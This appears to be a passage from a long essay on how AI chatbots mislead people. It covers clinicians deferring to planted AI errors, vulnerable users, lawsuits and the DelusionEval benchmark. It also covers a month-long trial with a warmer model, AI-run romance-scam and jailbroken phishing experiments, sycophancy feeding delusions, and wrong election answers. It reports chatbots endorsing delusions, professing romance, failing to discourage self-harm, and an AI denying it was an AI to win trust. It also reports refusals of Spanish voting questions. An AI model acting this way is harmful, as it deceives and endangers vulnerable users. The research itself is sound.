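- Labelled barely sensitive: 0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 20% = 48%

The doctors acted on the labels, which produced results that seemed to confirm them. To see that this confirmation was misleading, they had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but they left few of the supposedly sensitive patients untreated. Feedback was much easier to use in the puzzle experiments, where it revealed the right answer. A patient who follows a chatbot's dietary advice and feels better gets feedback more like the doctors'.

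The experiment shows that a medical degree and an average of 13 years in practice are little help in detecting a false pattern. It doesn't show that doctors are defenceless in their own field, because medical knowledge could not help with a disease that doesn't exist. But doctors can also go wrong in more realistic cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They reasoned significantly worse about six invented cases when the researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions.

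Results from simulations may not carry over to the clinic. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments uncritically. Notes written by physicians with the chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from those written without it. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

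### Rejecting good advice

Some experts may resist wrong advice from an AI because they are generally reluctant to take its advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to rely on AI too little and novices too much.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw the AI's diagnosis. When the two differed, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. The professors were harder to sway, but their final diagnosis was wrong in 15 of the 26 cases in which they rejected the AI's. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an oesophageal disease, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct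 diagnosis for a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with the correct one.

One simple measure of discernment is the share of true answers a person accepts minus the share of false answers they accept. In the third puzzle experiment, people without feedback scored 33 points in their early conversations (81% minus 48%). Those who saw only one-line messages scored −7, no better than chance at telling good advice from bad. They accepted fewer false answers, so they would look better defended if that were the only measure.

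### Knowing how to check

Formal education is probably a poor measure of how well a questioner can avoid being misled, because checking an answer takes specific knowledge, time and some willingness to do it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently.

People's habits also affect how easily they are misled. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study in which 77 people used a language model to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Researchers had added plausible false information to the model's output. Participants who relied on it too much tended to start without reading the task properly and to copy whole paragraphs, and some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. Those who relied on it less read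 the task carefully first. Well-educated people can also have bad habits, particularly when in a hurry.

People may also misjudge how easily they can be misled. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most of the trainee family doctors interviewed in Germany said that clinical decisions remained theirs. One said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Yet three said that an AI's output had come close to strongly influencing them in a real case, and some thought that younger or less experienced doctors were the ones at risk.

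A decisive experiment would need people whose expertise differs much more than the students' did, such as physicists and historians. They would all discuss the same physics questions, chosen without regard to what each person already knew, with an AI that argued for both right and wrong answers. The AI would need to be able to fool some of them but not all. If the physicists still accepted false answers as often as the historians did, knowledge would protect people less than the relative view implies.

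## Users in distress, children and older people

Many defences against manipulation depend little on knowledge. A doctor who hasn't slept for three nights, or a widow with nobody left to talk things over with, may accept an answer they would have questioned a month earlier. On the relative view, AI is likely to mislead people like these first, along with children, who have had less time to build defences, and some older people.

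### Vulnerability as a trait and as a situation

Age and long-term illness are present in every conversation a person has, while grief, isolation, an acute crisis and dependence on the chatbot are situations that can begin and end. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe a vulnerable situation as a combination of the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, the way the relationship with the AI is developing, and the design of the product, such as whether it is always available. A person can become vulnerable within a few months, after a diagnosis, a divorce or a lost job. Someone may also be hard to mislead about facts but easily drawn into an attachment to the chatbot.

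A person's situation can change their defences while the answerer's ability stays the same. In the capability-gap formula with k = 1, a bereavement that lowered someone's defences from 2 points above the answerer's ability to level with it would raise the chance of misleading them from 12% to 50%. A test of their defences before the bereavement would badly underestimate the risk afterwards.

Vulnerability that comes from a person's situation also affects more people over a year than at any one time. Suppose 2% of people are in a serious crisis in a given month. If crises occurred at random, about 21% of people would have at least one in a year. The true figure would be lower because the same people tend to have repeated crises, but it would still be well above 2%. A developer who thinks of vulnerable users as a small, fixed group will overlook most of them.

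Lists of vulnerable groups also don't settle which rules apply to someone who belongs to several. Xu, Ji and colleagues give the example of a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. They adopt the bioethicist Florencia Luna's idea of "layers, not labels", in which people are vulnerable to particular things under particular conditions, and can stop being vulnerable. But they still take group membership into account, especially for children. A chatbot may shape what a child expects of relationships before the child can question it, and age may be the only warning because the child's messages may not reveal this influence.

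A response meant to help can create a new vulnerability. Xu, Ji and colleagues draw on philosophers who call this kind of vulnerability *pathogenic*. For example, a chatbot that comforts a lonely person may gradually replace the people who could have made that person less lonely. The chatbot then weakens the user's defences as well as testing them.

### Lawsuits and reported cases

The best-known cases have reached the courts. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the suit after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. The companies also agreed in principle to settle other suits over suicide and psychological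 harm among teenagers, as Nolan reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). A settlement does not decide whether a chatbot contributed to a death.

Many more cases are pending. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe thirteen complaints filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Their examples include ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage suicide. The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the complaints are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent investigations.

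One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy organisation that brought it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who says that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. These are one side's accounts, and lawyers choose the clearest cases they can find.

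Clinicians have also reported psychiatric harm. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) point to a growing clinical literature on people who used chatbots heavily, and to conversations that preceded hospital admission, suicide or violence. Such reports can establish that someone was ill and that a chatbot endorsed the person's delusions, but not what would have happened without the chatbot.

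OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These are the company's own estimates, and such rare events are hard to detect. They measure how often ChatGPT talks with people in a dangerous situation, not how often it makes the situation worse, and many of these people would have been in trouble anyway.

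### Replaying real conversations

DelusionEval tests how models behave in such situations. Moore and colleagues obtained chat histories from 18 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, for example through delusional thinking. The histories contained 391,562 messages, and most of the chatbot's messages came from GPT-4o. The researchers picked 589 excerpts of up to about twenty messages each, removed identifying details, and gave the excerpts to newer and older models.

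For each user message, the tested model saw the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. The researchers then returned to the original transcript for the following message, so the model's replies never influenced the rest of the conversation. Another model, GPT-5.1, checked each reply for sixteen behaviours, including endorsing a delusion, attributing grand significance to the user's ideas, expressing romantic affection and discouraging self-harm.

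| Source of the replies | Replies with delusional behaviour | Replies that discouraged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 5.0% |

The drop from the original transcripts overstates the progress, because the researchers chose excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o on the same excerpts, its rate of delusional behaviour was only 50.3%. GPT-5.4's rate is still much lower than that.

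However, newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.1%) did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (56.0%). A version of Grok 4.20 showed delusional behaviour in about 70% of its replies. Claude Opus 4.7 used relationship-building language in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. So a developer can't tell from a model's general ability whether it is more or less dangerous in this way.

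Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had nearly the lowest rate of delusional behaviour but hardly ever discouraged harm. A chatbot that avoids reinforcing delusions can still fail to warn users against acting on them.

Chatbots responded worse in longer conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation. A separate analysis estimated that adding 100 messages increased delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship-building language by about 6, after accounting for how often the chatbot had already behaved in these ways. A single-question safety test would miss this effect, and people in distress may be the ones who talk longest.

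The judge, an OpenAI model, agreed with human raters 77.9% of the time and might be lenient towards other OpenAI models. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though a gap between 16% and 70% is hard to attribute to the judge. The conversations come from only 18 people, who volunteered them because something had gone wrong. DelusionEval measures what models write, so it doesn't show how much a better reply would have helped.

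### A month with a friendlier model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured effects on people in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, the UK AI Security Institute study that Gausen described. The study had 3,534 participants across two trials. In one, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

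The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model much smaller than the leading ones. They made it warmer or colder with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers they added to or subtracted from its internal activity as it produced each reply. The vector's strength ranged from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm, with jokes, displays of emotion and claims of personal experience), and 0 left the model's normal behaviour unchanged. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics.

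At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

Their attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, people became sadder when conversations ended, slightly more so with warmer versions, although most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Those who had talked to a warm version also said they wanted AI companionship in future more strongly, by 5.8 points out of 100. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that wish a month later. Gausen's summary, that people sought more companionship while enjoying it less, rests largely on these stated feelings and intentions.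 In the one test of behaviour, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after one conversation, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and their wanting rose or fell. In 23.0% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependence. Some people would fall into this category by chance because both trends are noisy, and people who talked to cold versions showed the pattern too, so the difference between groups is a better measure than the overall percentage. A warm version produced one extra case for every 23 people, or about 4 percentage points. A warm version combined with emotional conversations produced one for every 11, or about 9 points.

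None of this clearly damaged people's mental health. Warm versions made no difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing (0.00 standard deviations, −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional matters ended the month slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics. A comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests that the political conversations helped people somewhat and the emotional ones had no effect, so the difference may reflect a missed benefit rather than harm.

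The trial's participants were a cross-section of British adults, so it can't show what the same model would do to someone in crisis. Its most interesting result for the dispute over thresholds may be that, after a month with a warm version of the model, people were more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100. The researchers had not told the model to argue for this. The model was fairly weak, yet it changed what people believed about AI in general just by talking as if it had a life of its own.

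Attachment was strongest at a moderate setting of +0.5, and very warm versions put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a setting of about +0.3. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where warmth appeals most, so they could unintentionally move models closer to +0.5.

### Scams that begin with friendship

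Criminals, by contrast, try to create attachment on purpose. In a *romance-baiting* scam, a stranger befriends someone online over weeks or months and then steers them to a fake investment site. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked inside these operations, many of them trafficked and forced to take part. The scammers look for people who have money and seem lonely, eager to connect and unsceptical. They drop anyone who keeps expressing doubts.

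Scammers send messages in bulk and focus on the people whose defences are lowest, rather than trying to be persuasive enough to fool an average person. An AI that could fool only one person in a hundred would be useful to them, as long as it could identify that person fairly early.

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment on the friendship stage. For seven days, 22 people exchanged text messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI system built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which added typing errors and delays and denied being an AI. The conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. 46% of participants agreed to the AI's request and 18% to the human's, and participants also trusted the AI significantly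 more.

With 22 participants, that is a difference of about six people. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, so the AI may just have had the more appealing one. The staff were not experienced scammers, and installing a free app is a much smaller request than handing over one's savings. Most participants had university degrees, so the experiment doesn't compare vulnerable people with others. It still shows that, with models from early 2025 or before, an AI could keep up a false friendship for a week and then get some people to do what it asked.

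It may have done so more through attention than skill. Participants sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI, which always showed interest and was usually available. One said its company "was almost addictive". When it forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, participants accepted its excuse that it was forgetful. Some participants wondered whether they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided they were not.

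At the time, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because forced labour was cheaper than paying for a leading model. That may no longer be true. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) simulated romance scams and found that medium-sized open models could run them for less than a tenth of the cost of human workers. The leading commercial models reliably refused to take part, and very small models were not capable enough. Running these scams therefore requires some minimum ability, but well below that of the best models. The simulation involved no real targets, so it measured what the scams would cost, not how many people would fall for them.

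Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 108 older volunteers scam emails written by AI models, and about 11% fell for them. The study did not include younger people or emails written by human criminals for comparison, so it does not show that age made the difference. Older people may spend less time with chatbots, though scammers can contact people who would never use one. In the survey that began the month-long British trial, the odds that someone had used AI for companionship or emotional support fell by about 2% with each year of age. At that rate, a 70-year-old's odds are less than half those of a 30-year-old.

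### How agreement feeds a false belief

In most of the delusion cases, nobody gave the chatbot a manipulative aim, as a scammer would. A simpler process may be enough to explain them. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user takes the agreement as evidence and becomes more confident. Other people seem less understanding by comparison, so the user tells them less and they have fewer chances to object. The user then relies more on the chatbot and returns with a stronger version of the belief.

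The arithmetic is similar to that for two chatbots that run on the same model. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his colleagues are plotting against him (odds of 1 to 9), and he doubles the odds each time a chatbot agrees with him. Four agreements take him to odds of 16 to 9, or 64%, and seven take him to 93%. But if the chatbot would agree whether or not there was a plot, its agreement is not evidence of a plot, and he should stay at 10%.

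Now suppose that he also talks to a sceptical friend each time, and that the friend's doubts halve the odds. The two effects cancel out, so his confidence stays at 10% however often the chatbot agrees. If he stops seeing the friend, his confidence climbs at the rate above until he is nearly convinced. The numbers are invented, but they show why isolation can matter so much, even when the chatbot behaves the same way.

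*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) gives a mild example from Reddit. A user described a conflict with a colleague, and ChatGPT endorsed every negative interpretation, called the user's feelings justified and praised the user's bravery. The user later decided that they had been reading too much into things and that acting on the advice would have escalated an imaginary dispute. They avoided this because they could still step back and doubt the answer, which someone in a manic episode may be unable to do.

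The evidence for the individual steps varies. DelusionEval shows that models often endorse false beliefs, and do so more as a conversation grows longer, so the chatbot's behaviour can deteriorate along with the user's judgement. The British trial supports the claim that reliance grows. People who talked to the AI about emotional matters relied on it more than those who talked about politics, and the difference grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. They also became more comfortable telling it personal things.

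The evidence that chatbots displace human company is weaker. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reports on a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, the people best placed to help her. The case doesn't show that ChatGPT misled her or caused her to withdraw, since people hid such thoughts long before chatbots existed. In the British trial, a month with a warm model had no detectable effect on loneliness and social contact. If chatbots do displace human company, they probably do so over longer periods, or mostly among people who have little of it to begin with.

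Each of these steps takes very little ability from the AI, because agreeing with someone is easy and the user supplies both the belief and most of the reasons for it. A chatbot that agrees meets hardly any of the resistance a debater has to overcome. Persuasion experiments test whether an AI can move people away from their starting view, so they don't measure how safe a model is for someone who needs to hear that they are wrong.

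### Rates, self-selection and mirrors

Sceptics point out that a collection of cases doesn't show how often chatbots cause harm. With enough users, some will become delusional or suicidal while using any popular product. Noshin and Sultana found that about 2.56% of the discussion they analysed concerned delusions, but they had searched Reddit for terms related to sycophancy, so the figure can't be applied to users in general. OpenAI's estimates don't separate people whom a chatbot harmed from people who were already unwell. To learn how large the problem is, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or randomly assign users to different models and count crises.

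Although the objection is right about size, the claim that AI is harmless until it reaches the human level still fails. It remains unclear whether such harm is common enough to count as the *serious* risk in dispute between the two views.

Another possibility is that ill people seek out chatbots. Noshin and Sultana quote a user whose friend became psychotic after months of using ChatGPT, but the friend already had mental health problems. The man in the bipolar lawsuit also had a diagnosis. A person who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because of the mania. This could account for much of any link between heavy use and illness. The month-long trial avoids this problem by assigning participants at random. It found attachment but no measurable harm to mental health, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming chatbots for illness in general.

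Self-selection can't explain why models respond so differently to the same person, though. DelusionEval gave every model identical messages from the same 18 people, and the rate of delusional behaviour ranged from about 11% to 70% across models. The users' illness therefore did not force the chatbots to agree. If people with weak defences are drawn to chatbots, more of an answerer's mistakes will reach the people they harm most, so it needs to respond well to ill users even if it didn't cause their illness.

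The most interesting objection is that a chatbot that agrees with everything has no plan and only leads people where they were already going. Such a chatbot may not be manipulating anyone, but it can still mislead people, and someone who is 93% sure of a belief may act on it in ways they wouldn't if they were 10% sure. Chatbots also sometimes do more than agree. In the DelusionEval conversations, they told users that their ideas had grand significance and professed romantic feelings for them.

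The objection still limits what one can infer about more capable systems. Evidence that a model strengthens users' existing delusions does not establish that it could make them believe something it selects. The scam experiment is small, but it is better evidence on that point because none of its participants arrived wanting to install an app.

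## What deployment to a billion users adds

Nobody knows how often a chatbot leaves someone worse off, but with enough users even a very rare failure will happen every day. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, so a billion users is a reasonable round number for estimating how scale affects the risk.

### From a small share to a large number

In the bell-curve model of people's defences, an answerer with an ability of −2 can mislead only 2.3% of people. Out of a billion users, that is 23 million. Suppose that each week one in 10,000 of these people gets a misleading answer with real consequences, such as a wrong dose or a false reassurance about chest pain. Then:

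1,000,000,000 users × 0.023 exposed × 0.0001 a week = 2,300 cases a week

That is about 120,000 cases a year. All three inputs are illustrative. Doubling any of them doubles the total, so the most important input is the one that could be off by the largest factor.

| Inputs | Cases a week |
|---|---|
| As above | 2,300 |
| Half as many users | 1,150 |
| Ability rises from −2 to 0, so half of all users are exposed | 50,000 |
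| One exposed user in 1,000 gets a consequential misleading answer | 23,000 |
| One exposed user in a million does | 23 |

Companies know roughly how many users they have. The share of people exposed is much less certain, and the weekly rate is the least certain, because it combines several things that nobody has measured well. For example, an exposed user might ask a question with serious consequences once every 20 weeks, 1% of the answers might be misleading, and one in five of those might lead to harm. The weekly rate would then be 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2, or one in 10,000. If each of these three guesses were ten times too high, the total would be a thousand times too high.

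Cases this rare are also hard to find by testing. Across all users, the rate is 2.3 cases per million people per week. A developer who watched 10,000 typical users for a week would have about a 98% chance of seeing no cases, and would need to watch about 300,000 for an even chance of seeing at least one.

But the figure of 2,300 cases does not subtract those that would have occurred without the chatbot. Its users would have asked friends or read websites instead, and some of those would have misled them. If that would have caused 3,000 such cases a week, the chatbot has reduced the harm. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, made this point about voters to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Few people will spend hours researching their ballot in a county clerk's office, so it matters what they would do without AI. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an internet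 search, but he thinks AI tools have become increasingly accurate.

### Wrong answers about how to vote

The 2026 US midterm elections provide real numbers for part of this calculation. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, using questions taken word for word from Google's most common autocomplete searches. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of a sample of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

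Relatively few American adults were asking AI about elections. In a September poll of 2,140 of them by AP-NORC, a survey research centre, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

The United States has roughly 265 million adults, and 12% of them is about 32 million. If each asked one question about voting and 5.9% of the answers could mislead the person asking, nearly 2 million people would have received such an answer. The number who lost their vote is unknown and was probably far smaller. Some people only planned to ask, many would have seen the right date elsewhere, and the platforms and questions in the test may not match the mix in actual use.

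A person who asks a chatbot for an election deadline usually doesn't know it and has no reason to doubt the answer, whereas an election official would spot a wrong date at once. Because of this capability gap, the chatbots could mislead people without arguing for anything, and without anyone trying to keep them from voting.

The size of the problem depends heavily on what researchers count as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Across all the questions in Gardner's test, only 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a rate of nearly a third for answers about voting, but that figure includes incomplete answers as well as outdated ones. An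 incomplete answer may do no harm if the missing detail doesn't apply to the person asking.

Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Refusals send people who may already have fewer sources to look elsewhere, though they don't mislead anyone.

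### One model in place of many advisers

Human advisers also make mistakes, but they tend to make different ones. Suppose a million people ask the same question, and 1,000 advisers each answer 1,000 of them. If each adviser independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about ten will be, and they will mislead about 10,000 people. Now suppose all million people ask one model that gives everyone the same answer and has a 1% chance of being wrong. The average number misled is still 10,000, but there is a 99% chance that the model misleads nobody and a 1% chance that it misleads all million.

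A model with a billion users can give many of them the same wrong answer, which matters most when harm depends on many people making the same mistake at once. A million voters with the same wrong polling date might change an election result, while ten thousand confused voters scattered across a country seldom will. Identical errors are also harder for users to notice. Someone with a bad adviser will probably meet somebody who heard something else, but the model's users can compare answers and find that they match.

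Real chatbots fall somewhere between these extremes. The same model can word its answers differently each time, and its answers may depend on who is asking. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on a team that is studying this variation but thinks it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. A fault in a model therefore often raises the chance of error in every conversation rather than showing everyone the same false sentence.

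But separate models can share an error. PBS reported that when researchers tested five chatbots before the 2024 election, four wrongly answered that voter registration in Nevada closes weeks before Election Day. Nevada has allowed Election Day registration since 2019. Using a second chatbot to check the first would probably have confirmed the mistake.

Such agreement can come from a common source. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been inventing survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the firm's figures had appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 races. The New York Times and other organisations that combine polls had also picked up the figures.

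AI can also generate the bad sources that chatbots draw on. The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 of them. About half named no congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one. The reporters traced some errors to websites that appeared to be AI-generated. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited a site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". The site labels much of its content as AI-generated and had put the county in the wrong district.

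Central control also makes errors easier to correct than they would be among a thousand human advisers, who couldn't all be retrained in an afternoon. The owner of the Georgia site fixed the district once he knew about the error. Amazon stopped its Alexa assistant from producing voter guides after the Post contacted the company. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by 20 October ChatGPT was drawing on registration rules, deadlines and voting locations that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials. But somebody has to find the error first, and a correction to the model doesn't reach a person who has already written down the wrong date and left.

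### Private conversations about one's own weak points

Errors in a chatbot's answers are hard to find because normally only the user and the company see the conversation. A dishonest leaflet, by contrast, also reaches the other party's supporters, and one of them can take it to a newspaper. To check a chatbot, outsiders have to ask the questions themselves, as the Post and Gardner's organisation did, and if answers vary by user they may never see what a particular voter saw. Even experiments with volunteers leave few public transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow Hackenburg and colleagues to release most of theirs, partly because people revealed personal details and partly because someone could use the transcripts to train a more persuasive model.

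Companies can study their users' conversations in bulk. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that most people who asked Claude about the election wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. In judicial races, ballot measures and other contests that get little attention, people were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote. Voters usually know least about these contests, so people seem to hand over more of the decision where they are least able to judge the advice.

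A human swindler has to search for people with a weakness, as the romance scammers did, and may misjudge them, whereas a chatbot's users choose the subject themselves, often because they are confused or worried about it. Suppose a woman can spot a bad answer on nine topics out of ten. If she spread her questions evenly, she would miss a tenth of the errors. If half her questions are about the tenth topic, because that is where she needs help, she will miss half of them. The estimate of 2,300 cases a week could therefore be too low even if the 2.3% figure is right for a topic picked at random.

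### Exposure and attention

An answerer's influence on a population depends on how many people it reaches as well as how persuasive it is, and there is a good case that reach matters more. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon accepts the experimental results but compares a typical shift of ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

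Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree. They point out that exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. Their own figures fit this, because AI shifted opinions less than three times as much as untrained members of the public did, whereas one message may have a hundred readers and another ten million. A simple formula shows the consequence:

average shift in the population = share of people who take part × shift among those people

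If 1% of voters complete a conversation that moves them by 12.9 pp, the average voter moves by 0.13 pp. An advertisement that reaches 60% of voters and moves them by 0.3 pp has a slightly larger average effect, 0.18 pp. The 1% and the advertisement's figures are invented. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would raise its average effect to 0.26 pp, but getting 10% of voters to complete the conversation would raise it to 1.3 pp. Advertisers face this choice between persuasiveness and reach, and would normally get more from buying a larger audience than from improving the script.

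Few people are likely to sit through a dense political chat unpaid, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14-minute conversations like those in their experiments would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A campaign's chatbot must also get past spam filters, identity checks and people's reluctance to answer strangers. Labelling messages as AI-generated is unlikely to add much protection, since it has not been found to make them less persuasive.

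Simon cites work by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who put the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A million dollars would then persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. That is a real advantage in a close race, but a modest one for a technology that can write replies for almost nothing. Cheaper or better text can't lower the cost much further if most of the money is spent on finding people who will listen.

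People also seldom use assistants for politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that about half a percent of US conversations with Claude were about politics, which ranked next to home furnishing as a topic. Only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, which would be about one or two in every 10,000 US conversations.

### How long the effects last

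AI's influence tends to fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone from their experiments to take a follow-up survey. The 2,782 people who returned from the three experiments on political opinions had held their conversations five to ten months earlier (median ten).

| Persuader | Shift straight after the conversation (pp) | Shift at follow-up (pp, 95% confidence interval) |
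|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

AI's lead over the human persuaders fell from 5.6 percentage points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4), and the humans no longer had a detectable effect. In the charity experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

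The remaining 1.9 pp is small, but it is surprising that a single chat with a stranger still had any effect after so long. This lasting effect also makes it less likely that participants had merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought AI's effect might fade faster than the humans' because its long, rapid messages left people less time to think of objections. They saw no sign of this, as AI kept about 14% of its effect and the human persuaders about 5%, though both percentages are imprecise.

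A follow-up after one conversation can't show what happens when people keep talking to the same system. Suppose an assistant moved someone by only 1 pp in each monthly conversation, and each shift faded steadily at the rate in the table. What remained of the earlier shifts would add to the new ones, and after a year or two the person would be about 5 pp from where they started for as long as the conversations continued. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which may well be false because people can grow bored or suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the effect of repeated conversations.

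Fading also matters less when the effect leads to a decision that can't be reversed. A vote cast in November still counts if the voter's opinion drifts back in March, and learning the right registration deadline doesn't help someone who has already missed it because they had the wrong date.

### Campaigns and assistants

The attention argument is strongest against the fear that political campaigns or foreign governments will win over a country with large numbers of persuasive chatbots. These chatbots have to interrupt people who would rather be doing something else, and arguing better does little to solve that problem. Even an AI more persuasive than any human may therefore change little in this setting.

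It applies much less to an assistant that people open by choice. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them every day. These people bring their own questions, so nobody had to buy their attention. Political use can also be low on average but rise sharply around an election. Anthropic reported that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting. It defined politics broadly, so the 10% is not directly comparable with the half a percent that Free Systems found.

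Most people who ask an assistant about an election want facts. If the assistant has no hidden goal, the main risk to them is mistakes, however many users it has. Better data can reduce these mistakes, which is the aim of OpenAI's arrangement with Democracy Works. But a company that did want to influence its users would already have the audience that campaigns struggle to buy. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the firms behind the most persuasive systems could gain power simply by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

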